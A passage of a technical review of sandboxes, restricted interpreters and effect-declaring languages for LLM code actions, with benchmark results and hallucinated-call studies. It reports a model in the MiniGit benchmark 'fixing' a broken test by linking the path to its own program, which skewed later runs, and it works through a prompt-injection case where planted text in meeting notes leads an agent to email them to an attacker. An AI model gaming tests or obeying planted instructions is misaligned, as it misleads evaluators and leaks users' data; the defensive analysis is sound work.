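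For side effects, the more important difference is how much information the host gets about each operation. Suppose a container may connect to the company's mail server. An email to Bob and an email to an attacker are then both encrypted connections to the same address, so a network rule can't allow one and block the other. WebAssembly's standard system interface also grants access to whole folders, and a network permission there would be just as broad. Monty's host receives the call to `send_email` with its recipient and attachment, and can refuse that one call. The same difference applies to saved programs, since a hosted service can store the whole memory of a paused machine but can't identify what the code was waiting for.

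Developers can restrict a container in a similar way by cutting it off from the network and leaving it one channel for named tool calls, as OpenAI does with its JavaScript engine. The software at the other end of that channel can then observe as much as Monty's host can. But an escape from Monty still puts the attacker in a process with the application's privileges, while code in a container also has to break through the operating system's barrier. The two work well together, and Pydantic's commercial version runs Monty inside a container.

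### STELP checks and rewrites ordinary Python

A developer who wants to keep the standard Python interpreter can filter the code first. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that parses a model's program into a syntax tree and checks it against a list of permitted language features, functions and packages. The system then executes the tree one statement at a time, with controls such as a time limit for each tool. If it rejects something, a second model explains the problem to the model that wrote the code.

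To test STELP, the team took 164 short programs from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and had a Llama model insert faults from 12 categories, such as running text as code, opening system files or looping forever. People checked the results, which left 470 unsafe programs and the 164 safe ones. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%.

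The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The team built the permission list from what the safe programs in the same test needed, so nearly any inserted function was outside it. CodeShield had no such list. Some of the faults are ordinary bugs, such as writing past the end of a list, which plain Python would stop anyway. None of the 12 categories covers misuse of a permitted tool, which is the main danger for an agent that sends messages or moves money.

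STELP also runs some of its checks on a line only when it reaches that line. In one of the paper's examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds the result to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but the database has already changed. Its automatic retries can also repeat a side effect, such as sending an email, so developers should switch off retries for tools with side effects.

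STELP's controls typically added 0.19 milliseconds on 262 test programs. The average was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs were slowed much more, the worst by 520 milliseconds. In a separate test of 361 programs that used only permitted features, every output matched the expected one.

After feedback from the second model, the code-writing model repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten. Repairing programs is more useful than only blocking them, but a rewritten program that passes has only been shown to meet the same list of rules.

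The larger weakness is that STELP still runs code on the standard interpreter, so if it overlooks some way to reach a forbidden function, the code can call that function. Monty doesn't contain the function at all, so an attacker needs a flaw in the interpreter itself.

### PtcRunner uses a small Lisp

PtcRunner leaves Python behind. Models write PTC-Lisp, a subset of the established language Clojure with 211 of the 534 names in its core library. This program adds up all orders above 100 dollars:

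```clojure
(->> (tool/get_orders)
     (filter #(> (:amount %) 100))
     (sum-by :amount))
```

The arrow passes each result to the next line. Every external call begins with `tool/`, so a reader can find the side effects by searching for that prefix, which isn't possible in Python. A program can also start several calls at once with `pcalls`. It can use a tool to send a question to another model and specify the form of the answer, such as a yes-or-no value and a reason.

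Each program runs in its own process on BEAM, Erlang's virtual machine, with default limits of one second and 10 megabytes of memory. The separate processes keep a crash or a runaway calculation from affecting other programs. But all the BEAM processes share one operating-system process, so they add little protection if somebody escapes from the interpreter. In version 0.11.0, current in June 2026, the developers still warned users to expect bugs and breaking changes.

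As in Monty, a program can call only the approved tools, and the host has to check how it uses them.

### The email task in Monty

The email program runs in Monty almost unchanged. The developer has to decide what `search_files` returns, for example host objects that expose only a date and a text. Monty pauses at the search, the question to the quarantined model and the email, but not at the line that picks the newest file.

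If the notes contain a prompt injection, the third pause shows the host an email to the attacker's address. Monty gives no warning, because the address is just a string. The developer can make `send_email` accept only addresses from the user's contacts, which stops the attack and still lets the email to Bob through if he is listed. The host can also ask the user and keep the program paused until the user answers. As with Quasar, the request shows the real address but not its origin. The host could save what the quarantined model returned and look for the same text in later calls, but the match fails if the program has changed the text, even by removing a space.

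Monty treats the made-up function `most_recent` like any other external call. It pauses the program and passes the call to the host, which has no such function, so the program stops with a `NameError`. As in CaMeL, this happens only when the program reaches the call. But every external call goes through the host, so when `mark_as_sent` fails, the host can report to the model that the email was already sent, and the whole program doesn't have to run again.

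Developers can also switch on a type checker that examines each piece of code before it runs. If they give it descriptions of the tools, it should reject both made-up functions before the search, and probably the made-up method `files.most_recent()` too.

The budget notes go to Bob without an error, unless the user spots the attachment's name in an approval request, as with Quasar.

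## General-purpose languages with declared effects, written for models

A code action usually runs once, but models also write whole programs that stay in use for months and that other models later change. In a long program, a side effect can be far from where anyone would look for it. Ted Neward, who keeps a catalogue of languages for AI, gives as examples network calls in functions that should be pure and file writes in helpers that look read-only.

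AILANG, Aver and Almide are new general-purpose languages whose designers expect models to write most or all of the code. In each, a function with side effects must declare them in its *signature*, the line that gives its name, inputs and result. AILANG connects this rule to permissions, and Aver uses it to decide how to test a function. In Almide it is mainly meant to leave a model with fewer choices.

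### AILANG connects effects to permissions

Mark Edmondson develops AILANG with AI agents that write the compiler. Edmondson (2026), in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans*, gives this signature as an example:

```
export func process(path: string) -> string ! {IO @limit=3, FS}
```

The effects come after the exclamation mark. `IO` lets the function print to the console, here at most three times, and `FS` lets it read and write files. The list doesn't include `Net`, so the compiler rejects the function if it uses the network or calls a helper that does. In Python, callers couldn't tell the two versions of `latest` in the introduction apart. In AILANG, they would have different signatures:

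```
func latest(files: List[File]) -> File ! {}
func latest(files: List[File]) -> File ! {Net}
```

If a model later adds the upload, it also has to add `Net` to every function that calls `latest`, and a reviewer can easily spot this in the diff.

But the model writes the signatures too. If it follows planted instructions or misunderstands the task, it can declare `Net` as easily as it can use it. ELBA avoids this problem because the developer's own code determines the type. AILANG has a second check outside the program, where the person who starts it lists the permitted effects:

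```
ailang run --caps IO,FS process.ail
```

AILANG then blocks all network access, whatever the function signatures declare. Its designers call these permissions "capabilities", but they are set for a whole run rather than passed between functions as values.

The effect categories are broad. In AILANG, `FS` covers both reading and writing files. An older AILANG page describes a planned use in which one agent adds a cache to a function that loads settings, and a second agent rejects the change because the cache writes to the disk. But the function in the example declares `IO` and `FS` both before and after the change, so comparing the signatures would not reveal the new write. When AkitaOnRails (2026), in *AI Agents*, asked a model for an ideal language, the response described Haskell's `IO` as too coarse and proposed effects that name the database table or other resource.

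Purity also makes functions easier to analyse. In AILANG, a model can write a contract for a function, and the solver Z3 looks for inputs that violate it. Edmondson's example is a pure function that subtracts a discount from a price, with a contract that the result must not be negative. Z3 finds a counterexample, a price of 0 and a discount of 1, which the model can use to repair the code.

### Aver tests pure functions and replays the others

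Aver's author, Szymon Teżewski, publishes under the name jasisz. He designed the language for the people who review a model's code, and made it deliberately inconvenient to write. It has no loops, exceptions or variables that change, and not even an `if`. A signature with an effect looks like this:

```
fn euroRate(code: String) -> Result<HttpResponse, String>
    ? "Looks up today's euro exchange rate."
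    ! [Http.get]
```

The second line describes the purpose and the third declares the effect. A missing declaration is a type error. Effects in Aver can name single operations, so a function with `Http.get` may fetch a page but not send data with `Http.post`. A model could write `! [Http]` to cover both, but the checker suggests a narrower declaration if the function doesn't need all of `Http`.

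Aver's interpreter enforces the declared effects again while the program runs. A separate file can limit them further, for example to certain web servers or folders:

```
[effects.Http]
hosts = ["api.example.com", "*.internal.corp"]
```

Early versions of Aver dropped the effects when they translated a program into Rust for deployment, which left only the static check. According to the README, developers can now build the policy file into the Rust program, but they have to opt in.

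Declared effects also determine how to test a function. Aver's checker reports an error if a pure function of any complexity has no `verify` block, which lists inputs with their expected results. The README's main example is a payment function called `charge`. Its block has three cases: an amount of 100 succeeds, an amount of zero gives an error, and the third looks like this:

```
charge("x", -1) => Result.Ok("txn-x--1")
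```

The function rejects zero but accepts −1, and this line records that as the correct result. Such tests help a reviewer notice odd behaviour, but a model that writes both the function and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

A test can also state a general law, for example that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. Aver then tries every combination of the listed inputs, up to 10,000, and for some kinds of law it can export to Lean a proof that covers all inputs.

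This doesn't work for a function that fetches an exchange rate, because the rate changes. Aver can instead run the program once with the real services and record each effect with its result. Later runs use the recorded results instead of contacting the services, so a developer can check whether a changed program still makes the same calls with the same arguments. The first run has real effects, though, and the recording has no result for a call that only the new version makes.

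A developer can also replace an effect with a stand-in, such as a random number generator that always returns 4. These stand-ins keep no state, so saving a file doesn't change what a later read returns. An Aver program that depends on one effect changing the result of another has to keep the relevant state in its own data, where developers can test pure functions on it. Quasar solves a similar problem by passing a handle between calls that affect each other.

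### Almide reduces the choices

Almide has only one mark for all effects. Almide's *Functions* gives these two examples:

```
fn pure() -> String = fs.read_text("file.txt")
effect fn safe() -> Result[String, String] = fs.read_text("file.txt")
```

The compiler rejects the first function because it reads a file without the word `effect`. The second function has the declaration, which allows it to read the file but also to delete or upload it. The documentation describes no runtime limits on effects. Printing seems to be exempt from the static check too, since the standard first example prints a greeting from an unmarked function.

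Almide's `effect fn` is mainly meant to give a model fewer ways to go wrong as it writes code. Models write a program piece by piece, choosing among possible continuations at each step, and inside a pure function only calls to other pure functions are valid. Almide applies the same idea elsewhere by providing one name per operation and one way to write most things. *Design Philosophy* states that `effect fn` is "not primarily a safety feature", and the design would be weak if security were the main aim.

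A smaller set of valid programs helps only if the model has learned the language's rules. In Almide's own tests, the compiler checks a program only after the model has finished it, so it can't prevent errors as the model writes.

### The designers' benchmarks

Edmondson compared programs that models wrote in AILANG and in Python for the same tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILANG started 66.7 percentage points behind Python. It caught up in version 0.11.2, and the latest version at the time of his talk was 4.5 points ahead. Weaker models did worse, and some solved a task in Python but couldn't write working AILANG code for it.

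The improvement is impressive for a language that the model had not seen in training. The small lead over Python is less convincing. Edmondson used the results to revise AILANG, while Python stayed the same, so some of the gain may come from fitting the language to the tests. He also added harder tasks between versions, so the first and last figures are hard to compare. Neward counted 33 tasks in June 2026, and on a suite of that size 4.5 points is one or two tasks.

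The older AILANG page makes a stronger claim, that 67% of AILANG programs compiled, against about 45% for "Python-style code", in 264 benchmarks with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those benchmarks used version 0.3.14, long before the version in which Edmondson's later results show AILANG catching up. The compile rate doesn't measure whether programs solved the task, but 45% is hard to believe for Python written by these models.

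Almide's main measure is the "modification survival rate", how often code still works after models have changed it several times. Its benchmark, as the project describes it, tests the easier task of writing a small new program, such as one that computes a factorial. The model gets up to three retries with the compiler's error messages. According to a copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all 30 tasks, but only 47% on the first try. Llama 3.3 70B solved 17 of 28, with 33% on the first try.

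These results are better evidence that the error messages help than that the smaller set of choices does. Half of the tasks need fewer than 20 lines, and Sonnet 4.6 would almost certainly have written most of them correctly in Python the first time.

Almide's author also used MiniGit, a benchmark in which Claude Code writes a small version control system from a specification. An earlier README from Almide gives these figures:

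| Language | Average time | Average cost | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73.1 s | $0.36 | 40 of 40 |
| Python | 74.6 s | $0.38 | 40 of 40 |
| Rust | 113.7 s | $0.54 | 38 of 40 |
| TypeScript | 133.0 s | $0.62 | 40 of 40 |
| Almide | 206.3 s | $0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Almide took almost three times as long as Python, a gap its author attributes to the lack of training data. A later version of the comparison used Sonnet 4.6 for Almide and the stronger Opus 4.6 for the other languages, so its results don't separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

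The benchmark has faults. Dan Luu, an engineer, found that one test looked for the program in the wrong place. During a run in Go, the model fixed this by linking the missing path to its own program, so every later run, in any language, used the Go program for that test. Rust's two failures came from the missing path, and Rust passed every test when Luu rescored it. Two other tests pass even if the value they are supposed to check is wrong.

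The Aver project has a different kind of benchmark, intent-trace, which compares how legible Aver and several styles of Python are across 108 code changes. This fits the language's aim better than a test of writing code would. But models review the changes, so the benchmark can't show whether Aver helps human reviewers.

### Independent evidence on unfamiliar languages

As of October 2026, no one outside the three projects appears to have published a test of AILANG, Aver or Almide. Studies of other languages give some idea of what to expect.

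Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write the same programs in many languages. In the first task, agents without internet access wrote a decoder for the compression format Zstandard from its specification. In the second, they reimplemented the document converter Pandoc with many tests available. Luu scored both tasks with tests the agents hadn't seen. Less common languages tended to do poorly in both. Programs in more popular languages were somewhat more likely to be correct and cheap to produce, while static types made no consistent difference. Luu also found no support for the idea that models should use a powerful language such as Haskell.

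Some failures had very specific causes. Of the 40 Clojure programs the model wrote for the first task at medium effort, 36 failed tests because they used a conversion that stops with an error on byte values above 127. At the highest effort, 5 of 40 failed for this reason. Clojure did much better on Pandoc, where this problem matters less. Luu fixed more than 100 errors in his own experiments, expects that others remain, and warns against drawing conclusions about any single language.

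Other studies also find that models' performance depends on the programming language. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends a set of competitive programming problems from Python to other languages. It reports large performance gaps between languages across 24 models, with signs that some models are overfitted to Python. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* reports better results in Python and Java than in Elixir, a less common functional language. It also reports that, on 321 problems, each of five models scored 10 to 19 points lower in Oracle's dialect of the database language SQL than in the more widely used MySQL dialect. Models may have seen solutions to such problems in training, which would exaggerate the advantage of popular languages.

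To defend making Aver a new language, jasisz cited benchmarks in which models did better in Elixir than in popular languages. Luu thinks the claim about Elixir is probably wrong.

A model can learn an unfamiliar language from its documentation, at least for small programs. Flix is a research language with declared effects. In *Will LLMs Help or Hurt New Programming Languages?*, its lead developer gave Claude Code with Opus 4.5 the full documentation and access to the compiler, and had it write a tic-tac-toe game. The first version had about 350 lines and more than 20 errors. Most were syntax errors, such as `state.size` instead of `state#size`, and the model fixed all of them by reading the documentation and recompiling.

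The finished program used effects well. The function that picks the computer's move declared only `Random`, and general input and output appeared only in the main function. But when the developer asked for a tidier main function, the model first wrote one that ignored any failure to write the log file, even though the types made that possibility explicit. This is one program, and the developer of the language supervised the work, so it shows that a strong model can write such code but not how reliably.

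The evidence therefore favours familiar languages, but the disadvantage of a new one seems to shrink as models improve and get better error messages. TACIT's low retry rates also suggest this. Quasar avoids the problem by having models write Python and then translating it.

### Libraries and reviewers

Edmondson expects AILANG to improve once code written in it enters the training data. Almide's author describes a cycle in which reliable programs lead to more code, more training data and still better programs. Both outcomes depend on people using the languages, and few do so far. GitHub users can star projects that interest them, and in 2026 AILANG had 26 stars and Almide had 15.

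New languages also lack libraries. AILANG's standard library, for example, had no trigonometry until a model needed it for a space game. Edmondson replies that models needed outside packages far less often than he had expected, because they could quickly write their own versions, and that a human should approve any package a model wants to add. jasisz left out a package manager for the same reason. Writing code instead of importing it reduces the risk of running hostile code, but each project then relies on its own version instead of a library that thousands of people have tested.

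AILANG also compiles to Go and can use Go libraries directly, which solves much of the problem. But the AILANG compiler can't check what a Go function does, so someone has to declare the function's effects correctly, and the library becomes part of the trusted base.

Mark Seemann (ploeh) argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* that models should write in languages with as many automatic checks as possible, even if people find them inconvenient. He concedes that anyone who wants to review the code should choose a language they know, and he expects Python or JavaScript to win in practice. Aver is meant to let reviewers read a program's effects, purpose and tests without reading every line. This is plausible for side effects, but a reviewer still has to understand the program to judge whether the tests are the right ones.

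On the forum Hacker News, jasisz asked whether Aver should be a language at all, or whether tools and conventions for existing languages would be enough. TACIT and ELBA suggest a third possibility, which is to use an existing language whose compiler can already track effects, such as Scala or Haskell. Both also have libraries, experienced reviewers and code in the training data, so a new language would have to offer a clear advantage over them. Almide's MiniGit comparison includes Haskell, but it measures how well models write one program, not whether declared effects prevent mistakes.

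### The email task with declared effects

In Aver, the email task could be a function with this signature:

```
fn sendNotes(name: String) -> Result<String, String>
    ? "Emails the newest meeting notes to a person."
    ! [Disk, Http.post]
```

If the notes contain a prompt injection, the function sends them to the attacker without breaking any rule, because an email to the attacker needs the same effects as one to Bob. AILANG's `Net` and Almide's `effect` don't distinguish the two either. Aver's policy file can restrict the program to the company's mail server, but that allows both emails, as a container's network rule does. Declared effects don't record who receives a message or which data it contains, so the developer has to check the address separately, as with Monty.

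All three compilers should reject the made-up functions `most_recent` and `mark_as_sent` before the program runs.

The effect checks don't catch the wrong file, because choosing a file is a pure computation. Aver does at least require tests for the function that chooses it. A typical test would give the function two files and expect the newer one. The function returns the newer one, so the test would pass and Bob would get the budget notes. A test in which the newest file belongs to another meeting would reveal the mistake, but the model would have to include that case. If a developer finds the mistake later, they can replay the recorded run while correcting the program, without sending Bob another email.

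## Hallucinated calls and false answers

A made-up function such as `most_recent` is the easiest hallucination to catch, because software only has to look up its name. Other errors take more information to detect:

| Error | Example in the email task | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Function that doesn't exist | `most_recent(files)` | A list of the available functions |
| Package that doesn't exist | `import notes_mailer` | A list of the permitted packages |
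| Argument of the wrong type | `send_email(to=notes)` | The function's signature |
| Plausible but wrong argument | A real address that isn't Bob's | A policy, a narrower type or the user |
| False answer from a model called as a tool | `ask_model` returns Ann's address | Another source, or an estimate of the model's uncertainty |

Wrong arguments and false answers can pass an ordinary type check, because a wrong address has the same type as the right one.

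### How often models invent functions

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls by coding agents and found that 9,595 of them (7.9%) didn't fit the environment. Wrong files and paths accounted for 43% of these, missing modules and packages for 24%, and malformed calls to the agents' own tools for 15%. Undefined functions and similar names made up only 17%, or about 1.4% of all calls. The sample has four times as many failed runs as successful ones, which raises the overall rate a little; in successful runs, 6.2% of calls were faulty.

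The format of a call also affects how often models name nonexistent tools. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models 60 prompts each that were hostile or ambiguous by design. The models named a nonexistent tool 34 times when they wrote their calls as free JSON text, but only 3 times in 600 attempts when the provider's software held them to the declared tools and arguments. Those 3 cases all came from two small open models. A code action is closer to free text, because nothing restricts the names that a model can write in Python. Because the prompts were meant to provoke errors, these counts are a poor guide to everyday use.

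Unfamiliar names make the problem worse, at least for small models. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 23% of requests, and Qwen 3.5 9B for 19%. Replacing the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name raised the rates to 50% and 48%. The models strongly favored certain tool names, often producing the same one repeatedly even without a list of tools. Five published methods for reducing hallucinations helped with the original tools but made errors more common with the renamed ones.

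A check outside the model avoids this problem because it uses the current list of tools. Developers can probably also prevent some errors by giving their tools conventional names.

### Failing before or after a side effect

In the email task, Python reports the made-up `mark_as_sent` call only after the email has gone out, whereas the Scala and Haskell compilers reject the program before the search runs. When a static check fails, the harness can therefore request a new program and run it from the beginning without working out which calls have already finished.

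The 2026 version of Quasar makes use of this. When the translator rejects a program, it can send the error back to the model before any of the code has run. Mell and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 93 AgentDojo tasks:

| How GPT-5 wrote the program | Ran without error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Python | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Restricted Python | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| Restricted Python, with the translator's error messages | 89.2% | 67.7% |

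The numbers of tasks solved differ by only three or four. The restriction no longer seems to reduce accuracy much, though. On GQA it lowered the share of correct answers from 71.8% to 71.4%, whereas the 2025 version had lost about six points. About one in ten AgentDojo programs still failed despite the error messages, some presumably only at run time.

StateMirror, by Shan and colleagues, makes similar checks for ordinary coding agents. It parses each proposed command or script, lists the files, modules and names it needs, and looks them up in the project before anything runs. The checks took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. Of the errors the tool reported, 94% were real, but the published scores imply that it caught only about 72% of the faulty calls. StateMirror lets through names in Python programs that depend on values that exist only at run time.

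Even so, an early warning saves work. Without one, agents that recovered from a faulty call needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens, and in 30% of cases agents never retried the failed step successfully. On 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, and agents solved about as many tasks as before.

### Invented packages

An invented package is more dangerous than an invented function because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript packages. If an attacker registers a name that models often invent, which is called *slopsquatting*, a later program may install the attacker's code.

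In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this small group. The lowest rate was no lower than the best model's in 2024.

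These rates are easy to overstate. Churilov first reported 4.6% to 6.1%, but many of the imports counted as invented were correct and came from packages whose module has a different name. Others came from real packages missing from an old list. The corrected figures come from checks against the live collections.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several providers. Attackers have rarely done this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

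Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of its Python packages and 44.8% of its Rust packages. Users can also cause the error by asking for a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with 12 such requests for npm packages, and 10 of them each caused the error in at least 16 models.

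A closed list of external calls removes this danger from code actions. A program in Quasar or Monty cannot install anything, so an invented package causes an error instead of a download. Coding agents are harder to protect because they need to install packages. Installation should be an external call for these agents, with its own policy, such as a list of approved packages.

A validator has to reject any tool name that doesn't exactly match one on the list. Iyer tested a common kind of validator that checks a call's arguments against the tool's declared format. It accepted every invented tool, because an invented tool has no format to check against. Another design accepted names one character away from a real tool's name and let through a third of the invented calls.

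### Types as the model writes

Software can also prevent type errors while the model is still writing the program. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The model writes code one token at a time. After each proposed token, a checker determines whether the text so far could still become a well-typed program with more code added. If it couldn't, the software discards the token and draws another.

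In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. The checker searches for operations that convert a number to text and finds `.toString()`, so it allows that continuation and blocks a closing parenthesis. With six open models, the method removed 75% of compile errors on one set of exercises and 52% on another. The share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only about 3.5% in relative terms.

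*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six models and found that the constraint usually made the programs worse. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the exercises without it and 72.3% with it. The results probably differ because Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only when a program had failed to compile without it, while Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so it sometimes blocks correct code.

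For example, one model tried to call `isPalindrome`, a function to be defined further down. The checker doesn't support calls to functions that are defined later, so it blocked the name. The model then wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests for something unrelated. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

Constrained generation has a serious drawback for code actions, even with a perfect checker. Suppose the email program may call `mark_as_spam` but not the made-up `mark_as_sent`. With ordinary generation, the model writes `mark_as_sent` and the compiler rejects the program. Constrained generation blocks that name after `mark_as_s`, so the model may write `mark_as_spam` instead, which exists and has the right type. The compiler then accepts a program that takes the wrong action. It is usually safer to let the model finish, then reject the program and explain why.

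### Wrong arguments with the right type

A call can name a tool on the closed list, pass the type checker, and still be wrong. Iyer generated 400 calls that combined one tool's name with another tool's arguments, and 61 of them (about 15%) passed the check because related tools had fields with the same names and types. With a more realistic set of tools, only 1.5% passed.

Iyer calls these errors irreducible for any such checker. This is true for a given set of signatures, but developers can change the signatures. If `send_email` takes a `Contact` that only the address book can supply, as in the ELBA version of the email task, the checker rejects text passed in its place, though the program can still pick the wrong contact.

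Wrong arguments are a common kind of mistake. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which researchers labelled 3,892 cases of a wrongly used method and 2,560 of a wrong parameter in generated code. These counts depend on which programs the researchers chose, so they aren't rates.

A model can also make up the value itself. For example, instead of asking the quarantined model for the address, it might write `to="bob@example.com"` because many addresses look like that. CaMeL and LLMbda treat constants in the program as trusted, so their labels would not stop the call. Checking the address against the user's contacts would catch the error.

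A second model can review the call, but it may miss errors and flag correct code. In *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a model acting as judge missed eight real errors in each of two sets of programs, and in one set half of its warnings were about correct code. A simple lookup of function names raised no false alarms, but it missed wrong argument types and made-up names that happened to match real ones.

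### Sets of possible answers

Quasar has an optional mode for handling false answers from models that a program calls as tools. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the right one. Mell and colleagues adapted this approach from earlier work on programs that call neural networks.

In this mode, a variable can hold several possible values. If a model answers a yes-or-no question and isn't sure, the call returns {yes, no}. An object detector returns a list in which each item is either definite or merely possible. The interpreter then follows three additional rules:

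- If a condition may be true or false, it runs both branches.
- After the branches, each variable holds all the values that either branch could have given it.
- If an item in a list is only possible, the interpreter runs the loop for that item but also keeps the values from before it.

In the designers' version of the drink example, the detector marks four regions of the picture, two of them definite. The answers about alcohol in this table are invented:

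| Region | Is it a drink? | Does it have alcohol? | `found` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | | | {False} |
| 1 | Possibly | {yes, no} | {True, False} |
| 2 | Definitely | {yes} | {True} |
| 3 | Possibly | {no} | {True} |
| 4 | Definitely | {yes, no} | {True} |

At region 1, one branch sets `found` to `True` and the other leaves it at `False`, so both values remain possible. Region 2 is definitely an alcoholic drink, so `found` becomes `True` on every path, and nothing later in the program can change it back. The program returns {True}, even though the contents of regions 1 and 4 are still uncertain. If the answer for region 2 had also been {yes, no}, the program would have returned {True, False}, which does not answer the question.

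The detector's output stands for four possible lists, because each of the two uncertain regions may or may not belong in the list. The interpreter combines the values after every step instead of running the program four times, so ten uncertain conditions in a row don't produce 1,024 versions of the program.

The drawback is that the interpreter does not record which values belong together. Suppose one branch selects the budget notes and Ann's address, and the other selects the planning notes and Bob's. Afterwards, `notes` has two possible values and so does `address`. The combinations include sending the budget notes to Bob, which neither branch would do. The final set can therefore be larger than necessary, but it includes every result that the tools' answers allow.

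### Choosing the threshold

The size of the sets depends on a threshold. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 25%, a threshold of 0.30 leaves only "yes", while a threshold of 0.15 keeps both. Mell and colleagues first choose a threshold for each model that the programs call. In the second step, the *calibration*, they scale all the thresholds by the same number, which they choose using separate tasks with known answers.

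Here is a small calibration with one threshold and 20 tasks. All the numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Tasks whose set misses the right answer | Tasks with several possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 16 |

For a target error of 10%, we would choose a threshold of 0.15, the highest in the table with an error below the target, because higher thresholds give smaller sets.

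The calibration also tells us something about new tasks. Each task has a highest threshold at which its set still contains the right answer. Rank the 20 calibration tasks and one new task by this value. If the new task comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 21 places. When *k* of *n* calibration tasks miss the right answer, the new task can miss it only if it is among the lowest *k* + 1. The chance of this is at most

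(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) = 2/21 ≈ 9.5%.

### Results for a 10% target

Mell and colleagues tested the method on GQA and AgentDojo. They divided the tasks at random into a group for choosing the threshold and a group for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations across the 100 divisions:

| Measure | GQA | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Set misses the right answer | 7.9% ± 2.8 | 8.6% ± 12.8 |
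| Several possible answers left | 58.2% ± 8.3 | 84.1% ± 23.8 |

On average, both results meet the target, mainly because many tasks don't get a single answer. On AgentDojo, the program gave a single answer in only about one task in six. The ordinary programs, for comparison, answered only 71% of the GQA tasks and 63% of the AgentDojo tasks correctly. Meeting the target doesn't make the answers useful, since even a useless set of all possible answers would never be wrong.

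The error also varied widely between divisions. For AgentDojo, it averaged 8.6% with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so it must have exceeded 21% in at least one division. A developer who calibrates once, on one set of tasks, could therefore get an error far above the average.

The guarantee's 10% error limit applies to all tasks together, including those where the program returned a long list of possibilities, so it doesn't mean that a single answer is right 90% of the time. If all the errors had occurred in tasks with a single answer, about 19% of those answers would have been wrong on GQA and more than half on AgentDojo. The true figures are probably lower, but Mell and colleagues don't report them.

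The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks that differ from the ones used for calibration. A developer who calibrates on short meeting notes can't rely on it for long contracts, or after switching to another model. It doesn't protect against an attacker either. Text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model assign almost all its probability to the attacker's address, and the set would then contain only that address.

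The wrong file goes undetected for a different reason. The program picks the budget notes by the files' dates, which are certain, so the choice carries no uncertainty. Uncertainty about models' answers doesn't reveal a mistake in the program's own logic.

### When an uncertain branch has a side effect

Suppose a more careful program asks about the file before it sends anything:

```python
question = "Was Bob at this meeting?"
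answer = ask_model(question, notes.text)
if answer == "yes":
    send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

If `answer` is {yes, no}, Quasar's rule for uncertain conditions puts the contents of both branches into the running program. The arguments of `send_email` are known, so the interpreter can start the call, and Bob may get notes from a meeting he didn't attend. This can't happen in the normal mode, because the interpreter waits until the condition is settled. Running both branches does no harm in the drink example, since they only set a variable.

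Mell and colleagues don't resolve this. They require developers to supply an "abstract version" of every external function, and this version takes and returns sets. For a model, it returns all the answers above the threshold. They describe no such version for a tool that sends, deletes or pays. AgentDojo contains such tools, but the paper doesn't explain how its tests handled them. An uncertain argument raises the same problem, because `send_email` can't sensibly handle two possible addresses for Bob.

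A cautious interpreter could make a call with a side effect only if the condition and all the arguments have a single value, and otherwise ask the user. It could explain the doubt in its request, for example that Bob may not have attended the meeting. This would be more useful than an ordinary approval request, and it might prevent a call with the wrong file. But if calls were uncertain as often as the final answers were on AgentDojo, the interpreter would have to ask the user in most tasks.

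Another option is to run uncertain branches with mock tools, as Randori does in its practice runs. The program would then return a set of possible actions without taking any of them. The method would still need answers that software can list and compare. Mell and colleagues left BrowseComp-Plus out of this test because its answers and intermediate results are unstructured. An email address is easier to compare, but a summary or a draft reply would have the same problem.
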